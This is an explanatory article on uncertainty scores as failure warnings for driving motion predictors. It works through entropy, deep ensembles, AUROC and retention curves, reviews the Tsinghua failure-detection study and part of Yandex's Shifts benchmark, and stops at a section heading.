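# Predictive uncertainty as a warning of failure in driving predictors: false alarms, missed failures and calibration

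## What an uncertainty flag is and how it is scored

A motion predictor is software, now nearly always a neural network, that forecasts the positions of cars, cyclists and pedestrians from their recent movement and a map. Automated cars need one because braking and steering take time, and a safe path depends on where other road users will be a few seconds from now. The forecasts go to the planner, the part of the driving system that chooses the car's path. If a forecast is badly wrong, the planner may send the car into a gap that is about to close.

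Many predictors can output an uncertainty score with each forecast, a single number that should be high when the forecast is doubtful. Engineers can turn the score into a warning by choosing a threshold above which the system raises a flag. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that includes driving data from the Russian company Yandex, suggested that a car could respond to high uncertainty by driving more cautiously or calling on a remote operator. The path a planner proposes can also come with an uncertainty score, so it can be flagged in the same way.

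A false alarm is a flag on a forecast that turns out to be correct, and a missed failure is a confident forecast that is wrong but gets no flag. Research on how often each happens is fairly new. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) noted in *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving* that most work on failure detection for automated cars had dealt with perception, such as labelling the pixels of a camera image or estimating depth, and little had dealt with prediction.

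### One car at a T-junction

A predictor may have to forecast the path of a car that approaches a T-junction without signalling. In the Yandex data, each scene lasts ten seconds. The predictor receives the speeds, accelerations and headings of the surrounding vehicles and pedestrians for the first five seconds, along with a detailed map of the lanes, and forecasts the car's path over the remaining five.

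A predictor usually outputs several paths. The models that Malinin and colleagues tested return up to five trajectories, each a list of future positions with a confidence, plus one uncertainty score for the whole request. Shao and colleagues' network first divides probability among four maneuvers (going straight, turning left, turning right and stopping), then computes a trajectory for the maneuver. For the car at the T-junction, a sensible output would assign close to half the probability each to turning left and turning right.

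Whether the forecast failed depends on a definition, and the definitions differ from study to study. For maneuvers it is easy: the network picked the wrong class. For trajectories, researchers measure displacement error, the distance between predicted and actual positions. The average displacement error (ADE) over a forecast of T steps is

ADE = (1/T) × Σ ‖predicted position at step t − actual position at step t‖

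and the final displacement error (FDE) is the same distance at the last step only. Someone then has to set a limit, in meters, above which the forecast counts as a failure.

When a predictor outputs several trajectories, the evaluation must also specify which of them to score. Suppose the car turns left, and the predicted left-hand path ends 1 m from the car's final position while the predicted right-hand path ends 40 m away. Many papers score only the closest predicted path (minADE, minFDE), which makes this forecast a success. If the evaluation instead scores only the most probable path, and the two probabilities are nearly equal, the final error is about equally likely to be 1 m or 40 m. A flag raised on this car would be a false alarm under the first rule but might be a correct warning under the second.

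### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

The car at the junction is hard to predict because its driver may go either way. This uncertainty comes from the situation, and researchers call it data uncertainty (also aleatoric or motion uncertainty). *Stochasticity in Motion* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2024) uses the same T-junction to illustrate that more training data does not reduce it. Even after training on a million such junctions, a predictor would still have to give each turn a probability of one half when the driver gives no sign. That prediction is correct, so there is no fault in the model to detect, yet the uncertainty score is about as high as it can be for a choice between two turns.

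Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, comes from what the model has not learned. A predictor trained only on signalled crossings has not learned how drivers behave at a roundabout, even if they behave very regularly. More data would help. Model uncertainty is the part of predictive uncertainty expected to rise under distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on, as when a company trains a predictor in one city and uses it in another.

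A planner might respond differently to data uncertainty and model uncertainty. Data uncertainty at a junction is a reason to leave room for both turns, while high model uncertainty is a reason not to rely on the list of options. A single score that mixes the two does not show which kind is present.

### Entropy and the deep ensemble

The most common way to turn a set of probabilities into one number is entropy:

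H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and the unit is the bit. If the predictor gives left and right 0.5 each, H is 1 bit. With 0.9 and 0.1 it drops to 0.47 bits, and with 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.08. Four maneuvers at 0.25 each give 2 bits, the maximum for four.

Entropy taken from one network cannot separate the two sources of uncertainty. The usual remedy is a deep ensemble, several copies of a model trained from different random starts. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes the standard method, which trains five networks by default. Each network trains independently on the whole dataset, shuffled, and the resulting probabilities are averaged. Giving each network its own random resample of the data made results worse. A resample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct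 examples, and deep networks do better with more.

The reason for all this duplication is that the copies come out alike where the training data settle the answer. Where the data leave it open, each copy fills the gap in its own way and the outputs scatter. The scatter is the measure of model uncertainty, and entropy gives an exact way to compute it:

total entropy = average entropy + mutual information

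Total entropy is the entropy of the networks' averaged probabilities. Average entropy is the mean of the networks' individual entropies, and it represents data uncertainty. Mutual information is total entropy minus average entropy. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as how much knowing the model's parameters would reduce uncertainty about the answer. For an ensemble, knowing the parameters means knowing which network to use, so mutual information is zero when all the networks give the same output.

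Two networks are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Probability of a left turn (network A, network B) | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

The top row shows an undecided driver. Both networks give even odds, and all the uncertainty is in the data. In the middle row, the averaged forecast and total entropy are the same as in the top row, but each network is fairly sure of a different turn, so more than half of the total is mutual information. In the bottom row, both networks consider a left turn more likely and every uncertainty value is low, so there is no warning of failure if the car turns right. Ensemble members share their training data, so they can make the same errors, and measuring their disagreement can't reveal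 an error on which they agree.

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) is an early source for splitting uncertainty this way in neural networks. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the split as now standard for choosing training examples, withholding doubtful predictions and spotting unfamiliar inputs.

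Positions on a road are continuous, unlike a short list of classes, so computing entropy for trajectories takes an extra step. Shao and colleagues take the positions that different trajectories predict for the same moment, fit a two-dimensional bell curve to them, and compute the entropy of that curve. Doubling the spread in both directions adds 2 bits. At a T-junction, however, a single bell curve has its center between the two arms, where no car will go. Distelzweig and colleagues therefore fit a mixture of several bell curves to the end points of each network's trajectories, draw samples from it, and estimate the entropy from the samples.

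They then checked how closely the scores follow the actual error on nuScenes, a public dataset of real driving. Across four deep ensembles of three networks each, total uncertainty correlated weakly but positively with minADE (0.27 to 0.39), so in a linear fit it accounts for about 7 to 15 percent of the variation in error. In three of the ensembles, data uncertainty followed the error more closely (correlations of 0.34 to 0.38) than model uncertainty did (0.23 to 0.28). In the fourth, built from three copies of a predictor called LaPred, model uncertainty followed it more closely (0.28, against 0.19 for data uncertainty).

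Model uncertainty was most useful when the researchers damaged the inputs, for instance by scrambling a car's past positions or deleting three quarters of the lanes from the map. Its median on the damaged scenes was above the upper quartile for ordinary scenes, except when they blanked out half of every vehicle's history, which raised it less. Inputs this badly damaged are easier to recognize as unusual than scenes from a new city would be.

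### The four cells, and a thousand predictions

A limit on the error and a threshold on the uncertainty score sort every prediction into one of four groups. *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization* (Kose, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) classifies predictions as low or high error and as certain or uncertain, then builds a training loss from the four counts. Ideally, low-error predictions are certain and high-error predictions are uncertain. An uncertain prediction with low error is a false alarm, and a certain prediction with high error is a missed failure.

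In an invented example, a predictor makes 1,000 predictions and 100 of them fail. The flag marks 250 of the predictions, and 70 of those are failures.

| | Certain (no flag) | Uncertain (flag) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low error (correct) | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| High error (failure) | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| All | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

The flag catches 70 of 100 failures, or 70 percent, and misses 30. It also raises 180 false alarms on the 900 correct predictions, a tolerable-sounding rate of 20 percent, yet only 28 percent of its 250 flags are right. That share falls further if failures are rarer than one in ten. A paper that reports only one of these figures leaves out much about how the flag performs.

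The flag catches 70 failures, nearly three times the 25 that would be caught by marking 250 predictions at random. Among the predictions it leaves unmarked, 30 of 750 fail, or 4 percent, compared with 10 percent of all predictions. The share of predictions the flag classifies correctly is a misleading score, because a flag that never went up would get 90 percent and catch no failures, while this one gets 79 percent (720 successes left unmarked plus 70 failures marked, out of 1,000).

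### AUROC

The example uses a single threshold. Lowering it catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. To judge the uncertainty score without depending on one threshold, researchers plot the share of failures caught against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means every failure scores higher than every success.

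Suppose five forecasts have scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and those at 0.9 and 0.4 are failures. Pairing each failure with each success gives six pairs. The failure has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 with 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The larger example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs. If each forecast were only flagged or not flagged, with no finer score, and ties counted as half, its AUROC would be 0.75.

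The AUROC depends only on how uncertainty ranks failed predictions against successful ones, not on how many fail, so a poor predictor and an excellent one can have the same value. It also needs a yes-or-no label for failure, which is why Shao and colleagues use it for maneuvers but not for trajectories, where the error is a distance.

### The retention curve, drawn in two ways

The retention curve, which some papers call a cut-off curve, uses distance errors directly. It plots the error of the remaining predictions as one removes them, starting with the most uncertain. If the uncertainty score is informative, the curve drops quickly. Authors often add two reference lines, one for removing predictions in random order and one for removing them in order of true error, largest first, which is the best any score could do.

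"The error that remains" is ambiguous. Shao and colleagues average the error of the predictions still in the set. Malinin and colleagues replace each removed prediction with the true path, as if a human had stepped in and got it exactly right, and average over the whole set. If the five forecasts above have errors of 6, 1, 5, 2 and 1 m, in order of falling score, the error after the first removal is 2.25 m by the first method and 1.8 m by the second.

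| Forecasts kept | Errors kept (m) | Average over those kept (m) | Average over all five, removed ones counted as zero (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6, 1, 5, 2, 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 1, 5, 2, 1 | 2.25 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 5, 2, 1 | 2.67 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Shao's method averages the error over the kept forecasts, so the curve can rise, as it does here when an accurate forecast is removed and a bad one is kept. Malinin's method counts removed forecasts as error-free, so the curve can never rise, and even a useless score produces a reassuring slope down to zero instead of the flat line that Shao's method would give. For the same forecasts and scores, the mean height of the curve over these five points is 2.08 m by Shao's method and 1.44 m by Malinin's. Areas under the curve therefore cannot be compared between papers that use different methods.

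Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) name the two quantities in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Selective risk is the error rate among accepted predictions, which is 30 in 750 or 4 percent in the thousand-prediction example. Generalized risk is the share of all predictions that are accepted and wrong, which is 30 in 1,000 or 3 percent. They compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, ranking them by the area under the selective-risk curve and then by the area under the generalized-risk curve. The top three differed on five of the six datasets, so the choice of curve can change which methods rank highest, at least for images.

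They prefer the generalized version because the selective one gives very heavy weight to a few confident errors. When only a few predictions are left in the set, a single failure raises the average sharply. In the image example they examined closely, many of those confident errors were on ambiguous or mislabelled pictures. The preference is less clear-cut for a car, because nobody will catch a confident error, and a safety engineer may well want it to weigh more. In that case, the engineer should choose the weight deliberately rather than let the number of remaining predictions determine it.

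For right-or-wrong failures Traub and colleagues also derive a formula for the area under the generalized curve, with a for the predictor's accuracy:

area = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

With a = 0.9 and an AUROC of 0.75, this comes to 0.0275, which means that, averaged over all thresholds, 2.75 percent of predictions are unflagged failures. A random score would give 5 percent and a perfect one 0.5 percent. If the number of failures is halved and the AUROC stays the same, the area falls to about 1.3 percent, although the score is no better at ranking failures than before. A retention area always depends on both the quality of the predictor and the quality of its uncertainty score, so a reported improvement may come from either.

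### Calibration and coverage

A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose it gives a left turn a probability of 0.7 on many occasions. It is calibrated at that level if the cars turn left on about 70 percent of them, and overconfident if they do so on only 50 percent. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues stress that calibration is separate from accuracy. At the T-junction, a predictor that gives each direction a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated if half of the drivers turn left, but its best guess is still wrong half the time. Calibration is also separate from how well a score ranks failures above successes.

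Coverage applies to predictors that output a region instead of a path, such as a patch of road that should contain the car three seconds from now. It is the share of cases in which the true outcome falls inside the predicted region. A predictor with a target coverage of 90 percent meets it if the car ends up inside the patch in 900 of 1,000 cases. The figure means little without the size of the region, since a patch that takes in the entire junction will have nearly full coverage but be useless to the planner. In the literature on selective classification, where a model can decline to answer, coverage instead means the share of inputs that the model does not reject, as in *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) and the work of Traub and colleagues. By that definition, the earlier thousand-prediction example has a coverage of 75 percent.

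## The Tsinghua study of failure detection in motion prediction

Shao and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested whether uncertainty can warn of failed motion predictions across several predictors, scores, kinds of failure and places. They call uncertainty promising but say it "should be used with caution". Their results support both judgments but probably justify more caution than they advise.

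### The predictor and the data

Shao and colleagues started from GRIP++, a network that represents the road users at an intersection as a graph, so that each forecast takes the neighbors' movements into account. GRIP++ outputs a single trajectory per road user. They added a maneuver classifier and named the result GRIP+++. The classifier assigns a probability to each of the four maneuvers, and a second network then uses the graph features and one of those maneuvers to compute the matching trajectory. The input covers the past three seconds and the forecast the next three, at two positions per second, so each trajectory has six points.

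They trained a deep ensemble of five such networks to estimate model uncertainty. Five networks need five times the computation of one, which matters on a car. So for the maneuver stage they also tried evidential deep learning, which needs only one pass through one network.

The training data came from SinD, a set of 13,248 trajectories that a drone recorded at a signalized intersection in China. The road users include cars, trucks, tricycles, motorcycles and pedestrians. To test the trained networks in an unfamiliar place, the researchers used VA, a signalized intersection from the INTERACTION dataset with 3,775 trajectories from about an hour of traffic. They also tested two other predictors, Trajectron++ and PGP, on the 1,000 scenes of nuScenes.

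Drone recordings and hand-annotated scenes are cleaner than the data a car gets from its own sensors. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) lists misplaced detections, swapped identities and map errors among the upstream faults that make predictions worse. Shao and colleagues' results don't include the effects of these faults.

### The scores

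In the table, P̄ is the average of the five networks' maneuver probabilities, P_k is the output of network k, and H is entropy.

| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | H(P̄) | data and model uncertainty together |
| Data entropy | (1/5) × Σ H(P_k) | data uncertainty |
| Mutual information | total entropy − data entropy | model uncertainty |
| Negative maximum probability | −max P̄ | data and model uncertainty together |
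| Vacuity (evidential network only) | 4 / Σ α | lack of evidence |
| Average predictive entropy | (1/T) × Σ [1 + ln 2π + ½ ln det C_t] | spread of trajectories, averaged over the forecast |
| Final predictive entropy | 1 + ln 2π + ½ ln det C_T | spread of trajectories at the last step |

C_t is the covariance matrix of the predicted positions at step t across a set of trajectories, and its determinant grows as the positions spread out. The kind of uncertainty a trajectory score measures depends on which trajectories it includes. When five networks predict trajectories for the same maneuver, the trajectories differ because the networks do, so their spread reflects model uncertainty. The spread across different maneuvers represents data uncertainty, because the driver has a choice of maneuver.

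### Which maneuvers the flag catches

At the maneuver stage, the simplest score, negative maximum probability, did best. It uses only the largest of four probabilities and reached an AUROC of 0.918, where 0.5 is chance. Total entropy (0.911) and data entropy (0.903) were close to it, while mutual information was lower at 0.864.

The weak result for mutual information is expected from the T-junction example. At an intersection the networks have trained on, most of the uncertainty is about what drivers will do. On SinD, data entropy averaged 0.250 out of an average total of 0.318, or nearly four fifths. This uncertainty appears in every network's predictions, so it adds little to the disagreement between them, which mutual information measures.

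Single networks did worse than the ensemble. When Shao and colleagues tested each of the five alone, its negative maximum probability reached an AUROC of only 0.858 to 0.867. However, each network's AUROC measures how well its score detects that network's own errors. Averaging the five networks corrects some of those errors, and the ensemble's AUROC covers only the ones that remain. Part of the gain may therefore come from a different set of failures rather than a better score.

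The researchers chose no alarm threshold, so their AUROC does not translate directly into misses and false alarms. It can be converted roughly by assuming that the scores of failures and successes follow two bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.911, a flag set to catch 80 percent of the misclassifications would then also mark about 14 percent of the correct classifications. If 50 in 1,000 classifications are wrong, the flag would give 40 correct warnings, miss 10 failures and raise roughly 140 false alarms, so more than three quarters of the alarms would be false despite the high AUROC.

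### One network that reports its own evidence

The evidential alternative comes from Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*. An ordinary classifier outputs a probability for each class. An evidential one outputs an amount of evidence e for each class, a number of zero or more that works like a count of supporting examples. With Z classes, the rest is simple arithmetic:

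α = e + 1 for each class

S = Σ α

probability of a class = α / S

vacuity u = Z / S

The α values are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities and narrows as S grows. One pass through the network yields both a forecast and a measure of how much evidence supports it. The usual formulas are still the entropy of the class probabilities for total uncertainty and the vacuity for model uncertainty, as in *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library for uncertainty estimation.

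Three invented outputs for the four maneuvers show what the two numbers should be able to tell apart.

| Evidence (straight, left, right, stop) | S | Largest probability | Entropy (bits) | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0, 20, 20, 0 | 44 | 0.48 | 1.27 | 0.09 |
| 0, 40, 0, 0 | 44 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

A network should produce the top row when a scene is unlike anything in its training data. The middle row represents the undecided driver at the T-junction, where there is plenty of evidence but it is evenly split, so entropy is high and vacuity is low. In the bottom row, nearly all the evidence favors a left turn.

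Shao and colleagues' evidential network flagged failures about as well as the ensemble, with roughly a fifth of the computation. Negative maximum probability and total entropy both scored 0.912 for the evidential network, against 0.918 and 0.911 for the ensemble. These differences mean little, because the five ordinary networks, which differ only in their random start and the order of the training data, vary by 0.009 on the same measure. Random initialization alone can have a large effect. In *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026) trained 50 classifiers on one medical dataset, identical except for initialization. The share of cases each could accept while keeping the error rate at 10 percent ranged from 56 to 69 percent.

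The evidential network did worse on a different measure. Shao and colleagues also drew retention curves for the maneuver stage, plotting the accuracy of the remaining predictions instead of their error, and measured the area under each curve. The ensemble scored 0.988 with total entropy and the evidential network 0.978. Averaged over all cut-offs, 1.2 percent of the ensemble's remaining predictions were wrong, compared with 2.2 percent of the evidential network's, nearly twice as many. The evidential network's uncertainty ranked errors as well as the ensemble's did, so the difference came from the network making more errors.

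Shao and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that a penalty in the evidential training reduces accuracy. Sensoy and colleagues added this penalty because they had found that networks produce evidence for wrong classes when doing so lowers the overall training loss. It leaves out the evidence for the correct class and pushes the rest toward zero, a state they call "I do not know". They phase the penalty in over the first ten rounds of training, because applying it at full strength from the start can make the network answer "I do not know" too early.

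The paper's figures allow a check on that explanation. One evidential network is fairly compared with one ordinary network, and ordinary networks scored 0.979 to 0.981 on the same area when ranked by total or data entropy. So most of the gap between 0.978 and 0.988 comes from averaging five networks. The evidential network ranked its own errors much better than any ordinary single network did (0.91 against 0.87) but ended up slightly lower after filtering, most likely because it started out less accurate, as the authors suppose.

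How much accuracy evidential training loses may depend on tuning. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki report that it is very sensitive to the choice of loss, penalty and output function. In one run on a 100-class image dataset, they did not phase in the penalty gradually, and accuracy dropped to 1 percent, which is chance. The settings in *probly* also differ by dataset, with a final penalty weight of 1.0 for one image dataset and 0.01 for another. The result of 0.978 comes from one configuration, so it is weak evidence of the best the method could do.

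All five evidential scores, including those for data uncertainty and model uncertainty, have AUROCs between 0.909 and 0.912, whereas data entropy and mutual information were 0.04 apart in the ensemble. Arithmetic explains part of the similarity. If all the evidence favors one maneuver, the largest probability equals 1 − 0.75u, where u is the vacuity, so negative maximum probability and vacuity rank such cases identically. The two rankings can differ only when evidence is split between maneuvers, as in the middle row of the table, and the penalty probably makes such cases rare. Where half the drivers turn left and half turn right from the same approach, evidence for either turn is wrong half the time. Training therefore reduces that evidence, and the network outputs little of it even for a scene that appeared thousands of times in training.

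This fits a wider criticism of the method. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that a broad class of evidential losses pulls the Dirichlet distribution toward a target that does not depend on the number of training examples. The supposed model uncertainty therefore stays above zero even with unlimited data. They accept that such methods often do well in practice, but argue that they do so despite poor uncertainty estimates. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) explains how both can be true. The usual tests, including AUROC, depend only on how uncertain cases are relative to one another. An engineer can use the evidential score with some confidence as an alarm for misclassified maneuvers, but a planner should not rely on it to determine whether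 the doubt comes from the driver or from gaps in the training data.

### At an unfamiliar intersection

When Shao and colleagues tested the SinD-trained ensemble on VA, the average final error of its closest trajectory rose from 0.52 m to 0.99 m. At the maneuver stage, the share of wrong predictions left after filtering by total entropy, averaged over all cut-offs, rose from 1.2 to 2.2 percent.

A useful uncertainty score should have risen as well, but average total entropy fell slightly, from 0.318 on SinD to about 0.30 at VA. The largest probability averaged about 0.88 in both places. Someone relying on these two averages would have concluded that nothing had changed or that the new intersection was slightly easier.

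The total fell because its two parts moved in opposite directions. Mutual information rose by around half, from 0.068 to about 0.10, so the five networks disagreed more, as they should in a new place. Data entropy fell by a larger amount, from 0.250 to about 0.20, because each network on its own gave more lopsided probabilities than before. The paper doesn't explain this, but a larger share of the traffic at VA may have been doing something that looks obvious, such as driving straight through. Mutual information was the weakest of the four scores at catching individual misclassifications, but it was the only one whose average reflected the move to a new place. Flagging bad predictions and flagging unfamiliar places may therefore require different scores, a question that the Yandex benchmark takes up with far more data.

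The ranking was the same within VA. The AUROC was about 0.91 for total entropy, as on SinD, and about 0.86 for mutual information. The researchers argue from this that the approach could carry over to larger shifts.

However, VA is only one intersection, and it has traffic signals like the one in SinD, so the result is weak evidence about roundabouts or highways.

### Trajectories, and a maneuver nobody knows yet

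For trajectories Shao and colleagues used the retention curve of the distance errors. Because the area under it also depends on how accurate the predictor is, they rescaled it into an improvement score:

improvement score = (A_random − A_uncertainty) / (A_random − A_perfect)

Each A is an area under the curve. The study removes predictions in random order for A_random, in order of uncertainty score for A_uncertainty, and in order of true error for A_perfect. A value of 0 means the uncertainty score sorts predictions no better than chance, and 1 means it sorts them perfectly. For GRIP+++, the areas for the closest trajectory were 0.259, 0.119 and 0.066 m, which gives 0.140 / 0.193, or 0.725. Random removal does not change the average error, so A_random also roughly measures the predictor's accuracy without filtering.

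The next table gives improvement scores for GRIP+++. Its columns are three ways of measuring the average displacement error of the five networks' trajectories.

| Uncertainty score | Error of the closest trajectory | Mean error of the five | Error of their average trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the five networks, true maneuver | 0.725 | 0.813 | 0.790 |
| Spread across the four maneuvers | 0.636 | 0.694 | 0.677 |
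| Total entropy of the maneuver stage | 0.459 | 0.469 | 0.464 |
| Mutual information of the maneuver stage | 0.462 | 0.476 | 0.470 |

The top row shows the best result, but it is the hardest to use because it depends on information a car on the road does not have. To compute it, the researchers gave each network the maneuver the road user went on to make, then measured the spread of the five trajectories for that maneuver. A car would have to use the most probable maneuver instead, and the paper does not test that version.

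The errors in all three columns also assume that the maneuver was predicted correctly. If a car was expected to go straight but turned left, the error is only the distance between the predicted path for a left turn and the path the car took. Yet predicting the wrong maneuver produces some of the largest errors in traffic. Five networks could all predict nearly the same path straight ahead, giving a tiny spread, while the actual car cuts across the lane. The table doesn't measure how often the flag would miss such a case.

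The error is measured with the maneuver taken as given, so doubt about the maneuver cannot matter much to it, which is unfair to the scores from the maneuver stage. The Tsinghua study explains their low values differently, saying that trajectory spread follows the error more closely because it carries information about speed and acceleration. Both explanations could be right. If the errors included wrong maneuvers, total entropy would probably do better than 0.46, and the spread under a single maneuver would probably do worse than 0.73.

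The study's remark about speed raises the possibility that some of the improvement score comes from sorting road users by speed, which a car can measure without any ensemble. A fast car covers more ground in three seconds, so small differences between networks become larger distances, and so do errors. A stopped car has almost no spread and almost no error. The row for spread across maneuvers makes this explanation more plausible. As written, its formula ignores how probable each maneuver is, so even a car that is certain to go straight gets a wide spread, because a left turn would have taken it somewhere else. That spread grows with speed, and the measure still scores 0.64 to 0.69. The results do not include a comparison with speed alone, which would have shown how much the uncertainty adds.

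The middle column also flatters the flag somewhat. For squared distances there is an exact identity:

mean squared error of the five = squared error of their average + their spread around that average

The spread is part of the mean error, so a score that measures spread must follow that error to some degree. The right-hand column lacks this built-in link, and the top row still reaches 0.790 there, so the link accounts for only a little of the result. It is more likely to matter where the mean error gives much higher values than the other measures.

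At VA, the top row's score for the closest trajectory fell from 0.725 to 0.656, a moderate drop given that the predictor's average error had risen by 70 percent.

### Trajectron++ and PGP

The tests on nuScenes do not use the true maneuver, so they are better evidence of what would work in a car. Trajectron++ is a generative predictor that draws a hidden variable representing a type of behavior, then produces a matching trajectory. Shao and colleagues took ten trajectories from each network and up to fifty from the ensemble of five. PGP represents the map as a graph of lanes and learns which lanes a driver is likely to follow. It draws random numbers to vary the motion along the route, then clusters the many resulting samples into a few trajectories. When PGP came out, it led the nuScenes leaderboard on nearly every measure.

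| Error measure | Trajectron++, one network | Trajectron++, ensemble | PGP, one network | PGP, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest trajectory, whole forecast | 0.730 | 0.778 | 0.242 | 0.271 |
| Closest trajectory, final position | 0.683 | 0.742 | 0.302 | 0.373 |
| Closest trajectory from all five networks | – | 0.682 | – | 0.234 |
| Most probable trajectory of each network | – | 0.841 | – | 0.392 |

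Across all error measures, the improvement scores run from about 0.68 to 0.92 for Trajectron++ and from about 0.23 to 0.39 for PGP. The values above 0.9 are for the mean error over all trajectories, which partly measures the same spread it is being compared with. The bottom row is most relevant to a planner that acts on the likeliest path. There the flag removes 84 percent of the removable error, as measured by the improvement score, for Trajectron++ and 39 percent for PGP. An ensemble helps both predictors a little but does not come near closing the gap between them.

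Shao and colleagues attribute PGP's low values to the steps between the network and its output. PGP draws its random numbers from a fixed normal distribution, so some of the scatter in its trajectories comes from the draw and is unrelated to how hard the scene is. Clustering can then discard information about how probable each outcome is. If 95 of 100 sampled paths end at nearly the same spot and 5 end 20 m away, the standard deviation of the end points is about 4.4 m. Clustering them into two representative paths and counting each path once raises it to 10 m. Samples split 50 to 50 also give 10 m, so the score is the same for a nearly settled forecast and an open one.

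Clustering is useful in a predictor because benchmarks that score the closest of a few trajectories reward a set that covers every possibility, including the unlikely ones. But this coverage makes the set's spread a poor measure of the forecast's uncertainty, so a change that improves a predictor's benchmark result can make a failure warning based on its output less reliable.

To try to fix this, the researchers pooled the samples of all five PGP networks and clustered them together. The forecasts improved, with the average error of the closest trajectory falling from 0.945 to 0.908 m, but failure detection did not, as the improvement score barely changed, from 0.271 to 0.264.

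Trajectron++ and PGP seem to have faced tasks of different difficulty, which complicates the comparison. The researchers ran each predictor with its original design and training scheme, and the average error of the closest trajectory was 0.38 m for Trajectron++ and 0.95 m for PGP. A test set with many parked cars would be easy to sort by spread and would raise the improvement score for any architecture. The explanation from sampling and clustering is convincing, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the whole gap between the two predictors.

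This is why the researchers urge caution. A score that flags failures well for one predictor may do little for another, even a more accurate one, so they call for scores designed around how each predictor works. They consider the approach promising because nearly every score they tried beat random order by a wide margin, and because the ranking held when they moved to VA.

Later work tried to avoid the dependence on architecture by training a separate model to estimate the error. *Self-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023) adds a module that rates the predictor's performance while it runs. Shao, Li and Yu (2023), in *When Is It Likely to Fail?*, treat the predictor as a black box and compare monitors based on anomaly detection, classical machine learning, deep learning and ensembles, again by the area under the retention curve and the improvement score. Such a monitor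 can work even if the predictor's spread is uninformative, but it has to learn from past failures, which may not resemble those at a new intersection.

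## Ranking errors and recognising unfamiliar places in Yandex's Shifts benchmark

Shao and colleagues tested distribution shift at a single extra intersection, whereas the Shifts benchmark includes 600,000 scenes that Yandex's automated cars recorded in six locations. Yandex's part of the benchmark was the largest public motion-prediction dataset when it came out in 2021. Malinin and colleagues used this data to test an uncertainty score. The score ranked predictions by their error reasonably well, but it hardly separated scenes in a new city from scenes in a familiar one.

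### Dry Moscow, then Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor

The training set has 388,406 scenes, all recorded in Moscow when there was no rain, sleet or snow. They contain about 5.6 million prediction requests, each for one vehicle. The evaluation set adds 26,865 dry Moscow scenes and 9,939 shifted ones from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor in any weather. A separate development set for tuning takes its shifted scenes from Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin. The history and the forecast each cover five seconds with 25 positions, or five per second.

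Yandex sampled more heavily from scenes in which its own predictor had made mistakes, so the Moscow scenes are harder than ordinary Moscow traffic. This probably narrows the gap between familiar and unfamiliar scenes. Yandex also removed scenes in which the onboard system had failed or reported physically impossible motion, although a car on the road has to cope with those.

At the other extreme, many of the vehicles are stationary and hardly need a forecast. The evaluation scenes contain 433,576 vehicles tagged "stationary", 413,920 tagged as moving forward, and only about 56,000 tagged as moving left or right. As in the Tsinghua tests, a score may do well partly because it separates stationary vehicles from moving ones.

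### From fifty trajectories to one score

Both baselines are ensembles of networks trained to imitate the paths real vehicles took. The behavioral cloning model is a recurrent network that, at each step, predicts a bell curve of possible next positions from the scene and the positions it has already predicted. The deep imitative model also builds its path step by step, but it uses a normalizing flow, a reversible network that turns random noise into positions. Both models can compute the probability of any given path.

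The ensemble method, called Robust Imitative Planning, uses these probabilities to produce both the forecast and its uncertainty:

1. Each of five networks generates ten trajectories, fifty in all.
2. Every network computes the log probability of all fifty, including those that came from the other networks.
3. Averaging over the networks gives one value per trajectory.
4. The five trajectories with the highest values become the forecast. A softmax function turns their values into confidences that add up to one.
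5. The average of the same five values, with its sign reversed, is the uncertainty score for the request.

The cloning model's uncertainty score depends heavily on how wide the predicted bell curves are. If the networks double their predicted spread in both directions at all 25 steps, the log probability of a typical path falls by 25 × ln 4, and the score rises by about 35. Disagreement between networks probably matters less than one would expect in an ensemble, because step 4 keeps the paths to which the networks jointly assign high probability and drops those that are probable under only one of them.

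### Random order already halves the area

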